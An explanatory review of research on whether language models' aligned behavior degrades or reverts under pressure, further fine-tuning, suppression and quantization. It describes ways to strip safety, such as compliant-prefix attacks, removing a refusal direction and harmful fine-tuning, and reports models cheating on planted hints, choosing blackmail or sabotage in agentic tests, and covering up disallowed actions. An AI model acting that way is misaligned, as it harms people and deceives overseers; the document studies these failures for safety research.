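# Regression of aligned behavior in language models under stress, pressure and degraded operating conditions

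## What would count as regression in a language model?

In psychology, regression means returning to earlier, less mature behavior under stress. Some researchers apply the word to language models that behave well in ordinary use but worse under strain: when a user keeps pressing, a conversation grows very long, a task fails, time runs short, or an engineer compresses the model to save memory.

Saying that a language model regresses under stress implies both that its behavior gets worse and that it returns to behavior from earlier in its training. The second claim needs separate evidence, because a model can get worse without returning to anything it did before.

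Software engineers use "regression" to mean a fault, in a new version of a program, in something that worked before. A developer who says the latest release of a chat model "regressed" on honesty usually means only that it scores lower than the previous release. This sense of the word doesn't require stress or a return to earlier behavior.

### How a chat model is made

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of raw text, such as books, web pages, code and forum threads, adjusting the weights until the predictions are good. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the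 web.

In alignment training, which comes afterwards, developers use examples and feedback to adjust the same weights so that the model replies as a helpful, honest and safe assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a base model has learned to write a vast range of characters, real and fictional, and that the later training refines one of them, the Assistant, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Their account provides a convenient name, the default assistant, for the character that a chat model shows when nobody has asked for another role.

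*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then on long documents. It then went through supervised fine-tuning, where it imitated example replies; preference optimization, where it learned to favor the better of two replies; and reinforcement learning, where it was rewarded for answers that passed a check. These later stages also teach reasoning and tool use, so not all of this training concerns alignment. For the larger reasoning model, base training took about 47 days and the later stages about nine.

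The two phases are less separate than this outline suggests. The Olmo team added instructions and worked reasoning midway through base training to prepare the model for the second phase. A recent base model may therefore sometimes sound like an assistant already.

To show that a model has gone back to earlier behavior, researchers need a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from that earlier point in training. Few developers publish one for every stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their finished versions, using three base models whose developers had published every stage: OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, with 7 billion weights each, and Apertus 1.5, with 8 billion. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a popular open model, has no public base version at all. Companies with closed models don't release their checkpoints. Outsiders can therefore run a full test of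 reversion only on models far smaller than the ones most people use.

### What aligned behavior means when someone measures it

Tests of aligned behavior mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, is honest, follows its instructions, and avoids forbidden actions when it has tools that would let it take them. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) uses finer categories, testing 37 behaviors in 904 scenarios, many of which run over several turns. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator, and the model passes if it maintains its criticism. Another model scores each conversation from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more is a pass. Across 24 models, pass rates ranged from 42.8% to 90.0%. These figures compare models under pressure, but measuring how much the pressure changed any one model's behavior would require running the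 same scenarios without it.

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Differences between refusal rates are in percentage points, so a fall from 45% to 35% is 10 points, even though the model declines over a fifth fewer harmful requests than before.

Many studies instead report an unsafe rate, the share of answers that a judge considers harmful. The refusal rate and the unsafe rate need not add up to 100%, because a model can also fail to answer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, reached a final answer on only 63.8% of one set of harmful prompts. Of the answers it did give, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7%, making the model look safer only because it often failed to finish.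 The results also depend on the judge. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, one judge rated 39.0% of the OLMo 3 base model's answers as unsafe, while the benchmark's own judge rated 55.4% as complying with the request.

### Degradation and reversion

Degradation here means any worsening of aligned behavior under some condition. Reversion is degradation in which the new behavior matches that of an earlier checkpoint of the same model. A tester can show degradation by measuring the model with and without the condition. Showing reversion also requires giving the same requests to the earlier checkpoint and finding that the behavior matches in both kind and frequency.

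An unsafe rate that matches an earlier checkpoint's is weak evidence of regression, as the OLMo 3 checkpoints show. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues found unsafe rates of 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 5.3% after preference optimization and 3.9% after reinforcement learning. If stress raised the finished model's rate from 3.9% to 5.3%, it would match the previous checkpoint's rate, but that would not be evidence of a return to that checkpoint's behavior, because two runs of a single checkpoint at the same settings gave 3.0% and 3.9%. A jump to 39% would be a real change, but not clearly a return to the base model's behavior, because the stressed model might fail on different requests or in a different way. Unsafe rates can also exceed the base model's, as in a variant that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and reached 55.7%.

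Base models also refuse more often than people tend to assume. *SafeEvo* (2026), a study of the components that produce refusals, measured refusal rates of 15% to 48% in models with no alignment training. A model that complied with every harmful request under stress would refuse less often than these base models, so it would have done more than regress to their behavior.

The kind of failure can change from one checkpoint to the next. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measures how often models carry out a task as given and how often they silently override it. On safety topics, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 was faithful in 90.9% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and silently inverted the task in 6.2%. After preference optimization, it was faithful in 36.3% and silently inverted the task in 46.9%. Preference optimization had made the model worse on this measure, so returning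 to the earlier checkpoint would be an improvement, not a regression in any useful sense. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that models fine-tuned on narrow data can misbehave in quite different ways even when their overall rates of misbehavior are similar.

Reversion is also hard to test because a base model's behavior depends heavily on the format of its prompt. Marks and colleagues point out that a base model will act as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt looks like a dialogue with one. Latif and colleagues gave their base model plain text to complete and gave the later checkpoints a chat format. This is a sensible way to use each model, but any difference in behavior could come from the format as well as the training. A strict test of reversion would give the base model and the later checkpoint the same text, or try the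 base model in several formats.

### Four things a strained model might do

In an invented example, a hardware store runs a chat model under the name Marlow. The store instructs it to stay in that role, keep replies short and decline questions about other people's locks. A customer asks how to open a neighbor's padlock without the key. In calm conditions, the model replies, "Marlow can't help with a lock that isn't yours, but our own padlocks are in aisle six." Under strain, it might respond to the same request in any of the following ways.

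| What the model does | Invented reply | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the base model's behavior | "How do I open a padlock if I forgot the code? Which padlock is hardest to open? Home and Garden forum, 14 replies." | The base checkpoint gives the same sort of text for the same request |
| Returns to the default assistant | "I'm an AI assistant and can't help open someone else's lock. If you have permission, a locksmith can." | The finished model gives the same reply when nobody has set a role |
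| Switches to another learned pattern | "Neighbors never look out after dark, friend. Let's get you in." | The same character turns up on unrelated requests, and the base checkpoint does not answer this way |
| Makes errors with no pattern | "The padlock the neighbor is 40 mm, 40 mm, key the 40" | Ordinary abilities fall as well, and the errors differ from run to run |

A model that reverts to the default assistant is returning to how the finished model behaves without special instructions, not to an earlier checkpoint. In the example, the model breaks its instruction to be Marlow but still refuses, so a tester who counted harmful answers would see no change.

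It is much harder to tell whether a model is showing its base model's behavior or another learned pattern, and researchers have disagreed over a real case. Further training on computer code with hidden security flaws can make a chat model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) calls this "a regression to base model behavior". Giordani computed the probability that three versions of one Qwen model (base, chat, and chat with the further training) assigned to a harmful answer in which the assistant wishes it could kill dangerous people. The base and misaligned versions assigned it similar, fairly high probabilities, and the chat version assigned it a much lower one. He also compared the models' internal activity along a line from the base version to the chat version. In the deeper layers, the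 misaligned version had moved back toward the base.

This is the right sort of comparison, but it proves less than it seems to. The harmful answer came from the research that first reported emergent misalignment, so one would expect a misaligned model to assign it a high probability. Base models spread their predictions over many possible continuations. On a line that runs from base to chat, any loss of what alignment training added shows up as movement toward the base model, however else the model has changed in other directions.

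Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) support the rival reading in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. In emergently misaligned models, they found patterns of activity that correspond to a "misaligned persona", one of which strongly controls the bad behavior. They also produced emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training, so erosion of that training cannot explain those cases.

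Marks and colleagues report that the pattern controlling the malicious character is also active when a model reads quotations from morally dubious characters in its raw training text, so the character is in a sense old. But almost anything a model writes has some precedent in that text, so if precedent were enough for reversion, nearly every failure would qualify. The useful comparison is with what the base model does when given the same request, not with what it could write in some other context.

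A model that has broken down, so that its errors have no pattern, can appear to have returned to its base behavior. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, use the phrase "alignment regression" for models that lose safe behavior after compression. On a multiple-choice safety test, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.3 and the chat version 62.6. The crudest compression broke the chat version, lowering its safety score to 37.5, well below the base, and its average on general tasks from 68.0 to 34.9. With a better method it scored 51.6 on the safety test and kept most of its general ability. That is compatible with a return to base behavior, though a similar score on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of one. A broken model can also appear safe. When Latif and colleagues raised the randomness of an OLMo model's word choice far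 enough, its output stopped making sense, so the benchmark's own judge recorded no compliance with harmful requests.

A single failure may combine several of these outcomes. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training a model on a narrow harmful task both shifts it toward darker characters and damages its ability to keep characters distinct.

### Three kinds of stressor

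A stressor is a condition that a tester applies to see whether behavior changes. Sorting stressors by what they act on is useful because the target limits what a "return" could mean.

Some stressors change the model's weights, including further training and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Only these stressors change the model itself, so only they could literally move it closer to an earlier checkpoint.

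Other kinds of strain change the text that the model reads, as when a conversation grows long, a user repeats a demand or turns hostile, or the model is told that the stakes are high. The weights do not change, and a fresh conversation starts from the same model. The finished model could already produce any behavior that appears under this kind of strain, so reversion can only mean that its behavior resembles an earlier checkpoint's.

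The remaining stressors change the resources available to the model, such as time, tokens or tool calls. Telling a model that it has two minutes left only adds text, whereas cutting it off after 500 tokens imposes a real limit. Having fewer resources does not always make a model's behavior worse. Latif and colleagues ran Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning before the answer, using the same weights. The unsafe rate was higher with reasoning at all four model sizes. It rose by 9.1 points, from 31.7% to 40.8%, in the model with 1.7 billion weights, and by 1.7 points in the largest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

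The three kinds of condition often occur together. For example, a compressed model may be far into a long task with few tokens left. If it then breaks a rule, researchers can identify which condition was responsible only by varying them one at a time.

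## Does alignment training remove earlier behavior or only suppress it?

A model can return to an earlier behavior only if that behavior is still available to it. Alignment training could overwrite the old behavior, or leave it intact and make a different one more likely. Either way, the model stops showing the old behavior in ordinary replies, so researchers mostly try to tell the two cases apart by training the model a little more and seeing whether the old behavior returns, and how quickly.

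### The elasticity theory

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that the earlier behavior survives alignment training and tends to return. They use "elasticity" to mean an aligned model's tendency to revert toward its base model's behavior when trained further on a small amount of data. The paper won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, the main computational linguistics conference.

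The theory starts from the fact that prediction and compression are the same task. A program with access to a model's predictions can store a text in fewer bits by giving shorter codes to tokens the model predicts with higher probability. A token with a predicted probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. Better predictions mean a smaller file, so a model that learns to predict its training data also learns to compress it. A finite model can't compress all of its training data perfectly. Ji and colleagues assume that it learns the combined statistics of all its training datasets, weighted by size.

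Their theorem concerns three datasets: D₁, the large body of raw text; D₂, the much smaller set of alignment examples; and D₃, a still smaller set from some later round of training. Vertical bars stand for size, so |D₁| is the amount of raw text. The quantities γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, on a scale that makes the two comparable. The ratio k = |D₁|/|D₂| is large, and the ratio l = |D₃|/|D₂| is small. As the later dataset grows,

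dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl).

The two derivatives measure how fast the fit to each earlier dataset changes as new data comes in, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The fit to the alignment data therefore changes roughly k times as fast as the fit to the raw text.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. A pull on the pair puts the same force on both springs, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness, so the weaker spring does most of the stretching. The corresponding formula for a model is

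F ∝ |D| × ΔKL.

F corresponds to the force and is the same for both datasets, and ∝ means "is proportional to". |D| is the size of one of the earlier datasets and corresponds to a spring's stiffness. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from that dataset's statistics and is zero when they match exactly. ΔKL is the change in this divergence and corresponds to how far the spring stretches.

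Suppose that the raw text is 1,000 times the size of the alignment set, and take the constant factor as one, so that size multiplied by shift in fit is the same for both. If further training shifts the model's fit to the raw text by 0.001, its fit to the alignment set must shift by 1,000 times as much, or 1.0. A round of training that barely affects the model's general language ability could therefore undo much of its alignment.

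Parts of this theory are shaky. It assumes the model learns all three datasets together, but real training uses them in order. The proof also assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed curve, a Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the theory's main limitation. They also define the normalized compression rate as a constant minus the compressed length, so a higher rate should mean better compression, but their accompanying text treats a lower rate as better. According to the theorem, further training raises both rates, which would mean a better fit to both earlier datasets under the definition but a worse fit under the text. The theorem therefore supports the ratio between the two changes better than it supports the claim that the model loses its alignment, which has to rest on experiments.

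### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, which they call resistance, is that a model tends to keep its original behavior, so training it back toward that behavior is easier than training it away. They took three base models (Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, and Llama 3 with 8 billion) and trained each on general instructions, questions about common misconceptions, or safety examples. They saved a checkpoint after each third of the data and collected replies from each checkpoint. Then they trained earlier checkpoints on the replies of later ones, and vice versa, and compared the training loss, which is lower when a model predicts the training examples better.

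The loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, but the margin varied widely. For Llama 3 on general instructions, going from the third checkpoint back to the second gave a loss of 0.2268, against 0.3229 for the forward direction. For the smaller Llama 2 on misconceptions, the same pair gave 0.1719 backward and 0.1721 forward. This consistency is impressive, but an earlier checkpoint's replies may simply be easier for any model to predict. The earliest checkpoint had also already gone through a third of the fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that moving back toward the start of that training is easier, but does not show a return to the base model.

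The second prediction, rebound, is that a more deeply aligned model returns to its earlier behavior faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of its opposite. The models learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone and then a negative one in one task, and to give safe replies and then unsafe ones in the other. Models with more of the desired training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster after a small amount of the opposite training. The decline then slowed and leveled off, leaving them with worse scores than models with less of the desired training.

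The effect was stronger in larger models, across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues also compared saved versions of TinyLlama from different points in its base training, and found that the effect was stronger in models trained on more raw text. It also appeared in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the film reviews. When they reversed the order and taught the negative tone first, the models rebounded from that as well. If elasticity is real, it would therefore affect any small, late addition to a model's training, not just good behavior.

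Training on unsafe replies teaches a model to give them, so safety would decline somewhat even without any pull back toward the base model. Models with more safe training ended up less safe, which is stronger evidence of such a pull because the unsafe examples alone don't explain it. But Ji and colleagues infer the return to the base model from a steep decline followed by a plateau, and the plateau could also mean that the model had learned all it could from the new examples. They did not follow the effect through a whole training run, because of the cost.

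Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, came closer to testing reversion. They trained two chat models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 3,000 examples from a collection of harmless instructions, then measured how far each model's predictions were from those of its base and aligned versions. They chose the examples by gradient, which indicates how strongly an example would change the weights. High-gradient examples raised the success rate of harmful requests the most, from 2.1% to 18.4% in Qwen and from 3.2% to 15.1% in Llama. Examples near the median raised it only to 5.8% and 4.9%.

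| Model and training examples | Divergence from base version | Divergence from aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, median gradient | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, high gradient | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Llama, median gradient | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Llama, high gradient | 0.51 | 0.14 |

In both models, the more damaging examples moved predictions away from the aligned version and toward the base version. Llama still stayed much closer to its aligned version than to its base version, even though harmful requests succeeded almost five times as often as before.

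The movement may also be only partly related to safety. Bach and colleagues found that the high-gradient examples tended to be tasks with short answers, such as classification, where a chat model would normally write more. Learning to answer briefly could make a model's text more like that of its base version, regardless of any change in its refusals. They also checked whether these examples pushed the weights toward those of the base model. In one part of Qwen's final layer, the agreement was 0.119 for high-gradient examples and 0.104 for those near the median, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. There was no difference in the middle layers. They call this evidence preliminary.

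### What text alone can bring out

Elasticity describes how models respond to further training. A user's message doesn't change the weights, so the theory doesn't directly apply to pressure within a conversation. Two findings from 2024 are more relevant because they concern how a model produces refusals after training.

Qi, Panda and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that alignment training mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of its reply. Each token depends on those before it, so a reply that opens with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal. If an attacker supplies a compliant opening, the model starts after the tokens that safety training affects most, and it often continues with the harmful reply. The attack doesn't change the weights, so the capacity to produce that reply must have survived alignment training.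 Qi and colleagues proposed training models on replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal.

At each point in a text, a language model's internal activity is a list of thousands of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern across that list. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues computed a direction for each of 13 open chat models by subtracting the average activity for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. When they removed this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. In 2025, however, Wollschläger and colleagues found that several directions could control refusal in the same model.

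These results are good evidence that training suppressed the earlier behavior, since such small interventions could hardly restore an ability that training had erased. They are much weaker evidence that the model reverts to an earlier state. A chat model without its refusal direction still answers like an assistant, and it answers harmful questions helpfully. A base model given the same question might add more questions or, as in the *SafeEvo* measurements, refuse. Disabling refusal leaves the assistant's helpfulness without its restraint, and this combination need not match any earlier checkpoint.

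### Training a suppressed behavior back in

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained a bad habit into a model, trained it away, and then tried to bring it back. Because they had put the habit there themselves, they knew exactly which earlier behavior to look for. One habit was cheating on multiple-choice questions. If the prompt contained a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had given the answer as E, the model chose that wrong answer. The researchers measured how often the hint switched a model's answer to the planted one, counting only questions it answered correctly without the hint. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this exploit rate rose from 26.1% to 70.3% after training on 2,000 examples, most of which showed the cheating.

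They then tried to suppress the habit with 1,000 new questions that contained hints. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated sound reasoning that led to the right answer. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and received a reward for correct ones. Their method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), extends the idea behind Qi and colleagues' remedy. For PEARL, they cut off saved replies from the cheating model at random points and had the model under training continue from there, with a reward for recovering. The model thus practiced recovering from a bad answer at any point, not only in the first few tokens.

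To test whether the suppression would last, they trained copies of each suppressed model on either 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples or 2,000 examples of the original cheating. The table gives the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Suppression method | Right after suppression | After unrelated reasoning examples | After cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
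| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

With the two standard methods, harmless training on an unrelated subject nearly doubled the cheating, a return of the kind elasticity predicts, but the rate stayed below the original model's 26.1%. The results for the cheating examples fit less well with a strong rebound. About the same amount of data that had first taken the model to 70.3% now took it only about half as far. The two rounds of training may not have been equally intensive, but these results show no sign that the old habit was easier to learn the second time.

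Supervised training on partial bad answers followed by a correction, a method adapted from Qi and colleagues, did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Its exploit rate was 8.4% after suppression and rose to 35.4% after the cheating examples. PEARL wasn't always the most durable method. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better against 2,000 cheating examples, probably because it could target the hints directly.

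The second habit was emergent misalignment, which He and colleagues produced in GPT-OSS-20B by training it on insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of open-ended test prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on general safety examples cut this rate to 3.83%, but it rose to 7.21% after training on 2,000 more examples of insecure code and to 14.82% after 18,000. After reinforcement learning instead, the same 18,000 examples raised the rate from 3.15% to 6.28%. After PEARL, the rate stayed below 2%. Further training on unrelated reasoning examples made little difference in this case.

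How much of a behavior comes back therefore depends on how it was suppressed and on what the later training contains. But He and colleagues had planted both habits with a fairly small amount of fine-tuning, whereas ordinary alignment training has to suppress tendencies that a model picked up from trillions of tokens of raw text. Those might be harder to suppress for good.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found a more extreme result with a much smaller model. They trained a model with 810,496 weights to recite a secret, such as a five-digit number, after a particular opening. They edited different parts of the model until it no longer recited the secret, and then trained it on the secret again. Whichever part they had edited, the secret came back with a probability above 90% within one to three training steps. They conclude that a secret that returns in one step "was not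 removed".

Fast relearning usually suggests that something survived, as it does for extinguished responses in animals. But this comparison doesn't include a model that had never seen the secret, so it doesn't show how quickly such a small model would learn a short string from scratch. The results table also lists the unedited model as needing two steps, even though it could already recite the secret, so small differences in step counts aren't reliable evidence. When Rupa and Andy instead trained the edited model for fifty steps on background text without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3%.

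Their better evidence that something survives comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained it to distinguish memorized openings from similar ones that the model had not memorized. In one experiment, they took a version of the small model that had memorized nine secrets and trained it to imitate a model that had never memorized any. It almost completely stopped reciting the secrets. The probe still reached 92% accuracy on it, compared with at most 66% on the model it imitated, so the two models differed internally even though they behaved alike.

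That remaining trace may not provide a way to restore the behavior. In Pythia-70M, a small public model that had memorized passages such as software licenses, Rupa and Andy removed the direction that the probe read at one layer, and the model still recited the passages almost as well as before. The trace is therefore at least partly separate from the mechanism of recitation, so finding the trace doesn't prove that the mechanism is intact. Rupa and Andy also cite earlier studies in which supposedly unlearned material returned after harmless fine-tuning or just rounding the weights.

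Training that misaligns a model and training that realigns it can both have lasting effects, so the model may not return to the same state after each round. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, used six fine-tuning methods to misalign four safety-trained models and then realign them. The most effective method for breaking alignment was not the most effective for restoring it, some models resisted more than others, and earlier rounds had residual effects on later ones.

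### Alignment training that reaches further

The evidence so far mostly concerns training that teaches a model what to do through examples of the desired behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts at Anthropic to change more than what a model does. The work began because the Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios where they acted as autonomous agents. According to Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials.

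Kutasov and colleagues attribute this largely to a gap in Claude 4's alignment training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They suggest that where such training covers too little, a model "tends to revert to the pretraining prior", the expectations it formed from raw text. In these scenarios, it would treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and do what an AI in that story would do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

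Researchers tested this idea by changing the base model's predictions about how an AI behaves. Before ordinary chat training, they trained it on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI behaves well, none of them specifically about blackmail. The finished model misbehaved significantly less than one that had skipped the stories. In a larger version, with stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The experiment shows that predictions learned before chat training still influence the finished model. It doesn't show reversion in the strict sense, which would require comparing the finished model's actions with the base model's in the same scenarios. If the original alignment training never covered these situations, the old tendency had persisted throughout rather than disappearing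 and returning.

The content of the training examples also mattered. Training Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the test, with replies in which the model behaved well, reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the model also reasoned about ethics and values in its replies, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of examples. Kutasov and colleagues matched the 1% rate with 3 million tokens of quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Without the step in which Claude revised the advice to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

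Training on the advice data also produced better results on a broader set of alignment tests, whereas training on scenarios like the test mostly improved scores on that test. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation.

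These improvements also lasted through later training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them with constitutional documents, and then trained all four with reinforcement learning. The versions that were better aligned beforehand were still better aligned afterward. But the reinforcement learning tasks targeted harmlessness, so they had the same aim as the earlier training. The test by He and colleagues was harsher, because they trained their models on the behavior they had suppressed.

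There are also signs that the new character hasn't fully replaced what was there before. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. This difference remained even in Opus 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues take it to mean that the model is "still not fully attaching to the Claude persona".

By December 2026 Anthropic had been using these methods in its production models for more than a year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, nevertheless reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. A perfect score on the blackmail evaluation therefore does not guarantee good conduct elsewhere. The incidents may not be a return of older behavior, since the alignment training may never have covered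 such situations, or other training may have taught the behavior.

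## Does quantization bring earlier behavior back?

Developers usually test a chat model with 16 bits per weight. People who run it on a laptop or phone often use a copy that someone else has quantized to 4 bits, which takes up about a quarter of the space. Quantizing involves little or no further training, so the elasticity theory doesn't cover it. But it rounds the weights, which could in principle erase the small adjustments that alignment training made and leave a model closer to the base model.

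### How rounding can lose or exaggerate a change

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, works on a small group of weights at a time, often 64. A program finds the weight furthest from zero and uses it to set a step size for the group. It divides each weight by the step, rounds the result to a whole number, and stores that number in a few bits. To run the model, the computer multiplies each stored number by the step again. For N bits, the formula is

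Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

Here w is the original weight, Q(w) is its value after rounding, and Δ is the step. Four bits can represent sixteen whole numbers, from −8 to 7. If the weight furthest from zero is −0.80, the step is 0.80/8 = 0.10, and a weight of 0.32 is stored as 3 and used as 0.30. With 8 bits, the step is 0.80/128 = 0.00625, and the same weight becomes 0.31875.

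Suppose that alignment training added 0.02 to each of two weights in this group.

| Weight before and after alignment training | After 4-bit rounding | After 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.30 (change lost) | 0.31875 → 0.3375 (change of about 0.019) |
| 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.30 → 0.40 (change of 0.10) | 0.3375 → 0.3625 (change of 0.025) |

At 4 bits, the first weight ends up where it would have been without alignment training. The second crosses the boundary at 0.35, so rounding makes its change five times as large. If the weights are spread evenly within each step, a change of 0.02 moves one weight in five across a boundary, and the average change is still 0.02. Rounding therefore replaces a small change in every weight with a large change in a few. This could bring back earlier behavior, exaggerate the later training or add noise, and only experiments can show which.

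Other methods, such as the widely used GPTQ and AWQ, choose the rounded values more carefully. They run sample text through the model and try to keep each layer's output close to the original. llama.cpp, which is popular for running models on personal computers, has its own formats, including Q4_K_M, which averages about 5 bits per weight. Two copies of a model described as "4-bit" can therefore have quite different rounding errors.

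### Removed text that returns

The clearest case of reversion comes from machine unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular text, such as private data or copyrighted books. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied six unlearning methods to models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, and then quantized the results. Four of the methods included a constraint to protect the model's other knowledge. With these, the models retained an average of 21% of the material they were supposed to forget at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit rounding. (Wee and colleagues, among others, cite the 83% as a maximum, but it is an average.)

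One method trains the model to make the novels' text less probable while keeping its predictions on related fan-written material roughly the same. Its results on the novels show how closely the quantized model resembled the model before this training. The scores measure overlap with the correct text, so higher scores indicate more knowledge.

| Model | Reciting the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions about related material |
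|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning, full precision | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Before unlearning, 4-bit | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| After unlearning, full precision | 13.0 | 15.1 | 33.7 |
| After unlearning, 8-bit | 12.4 | 10.1 | 35.1 |
| After unlearning, 4-bit | 75.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| Trained without the novels, 4-bit | 13.6 | 24.1 | 62.0 |

After 4-bit rounding, the unlearned model was close to the rounded original on all three measures. Even the damage to its knowledge of related material disappeared. The model trained without the novels didn't start reciting them when rounded, so the knowledge must have survived in the unlearned model, and the result meets the strict test for reversion.

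Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning has to leave the rest of the model intact, so developers use very small learning rates, typically 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 in the main training of Llama 3 8B. Most weights change so little that 4-bit quantization rounds them to the same values as before unlearning. At 8 bits, the steps between values are sixteen times finer, so more of the changes survive and the text stays forgotten. The quantization methods GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much of the text as simple rounding did.

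This explanation leaves out the few weights that cross a boundary and overshoot, but a second experiment supports it. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes by raising the learning rate, and confined them to the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. With the method in the table, this lowered the recitation score after 4-bit rounding from 75.6 to 16.4. However, it also lowered the score on related material after rounding from 51.3 to 35.5, and with another method the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

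How easily quantization erases alignment training depends on how far the training moves the weights and how much of its effect relies on many tiny changes. Unlearning is close to a worst case because its designers try to change the model as little as possible. If ordinary alignment training were as fragile, 4-bit copies of chat models should consistently refuse less often than the originals.

### Why audits of refusal disagree

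Quantization doesn't consistently bring earlier behavior back. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) audited 66 quantized variants, using a language model as a judge and checking its labels against human ones. According to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, they found no quantization method that was consistently the safest. Wee and colleagues cite the same audit as evidence that quantization can make models revert to unsafe behavior. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, highlight its finding that the choice of method mattered more for smaller models. They also describe earlier studies in which moderate quantization made models more resistant to some attacks.

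One reason for the disagreement is that quantization methods differ even at the same number of bits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format across six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The table shows the largest change in refusal rate, in either direction, measured with a judge model for some of the formats.

| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
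|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 |
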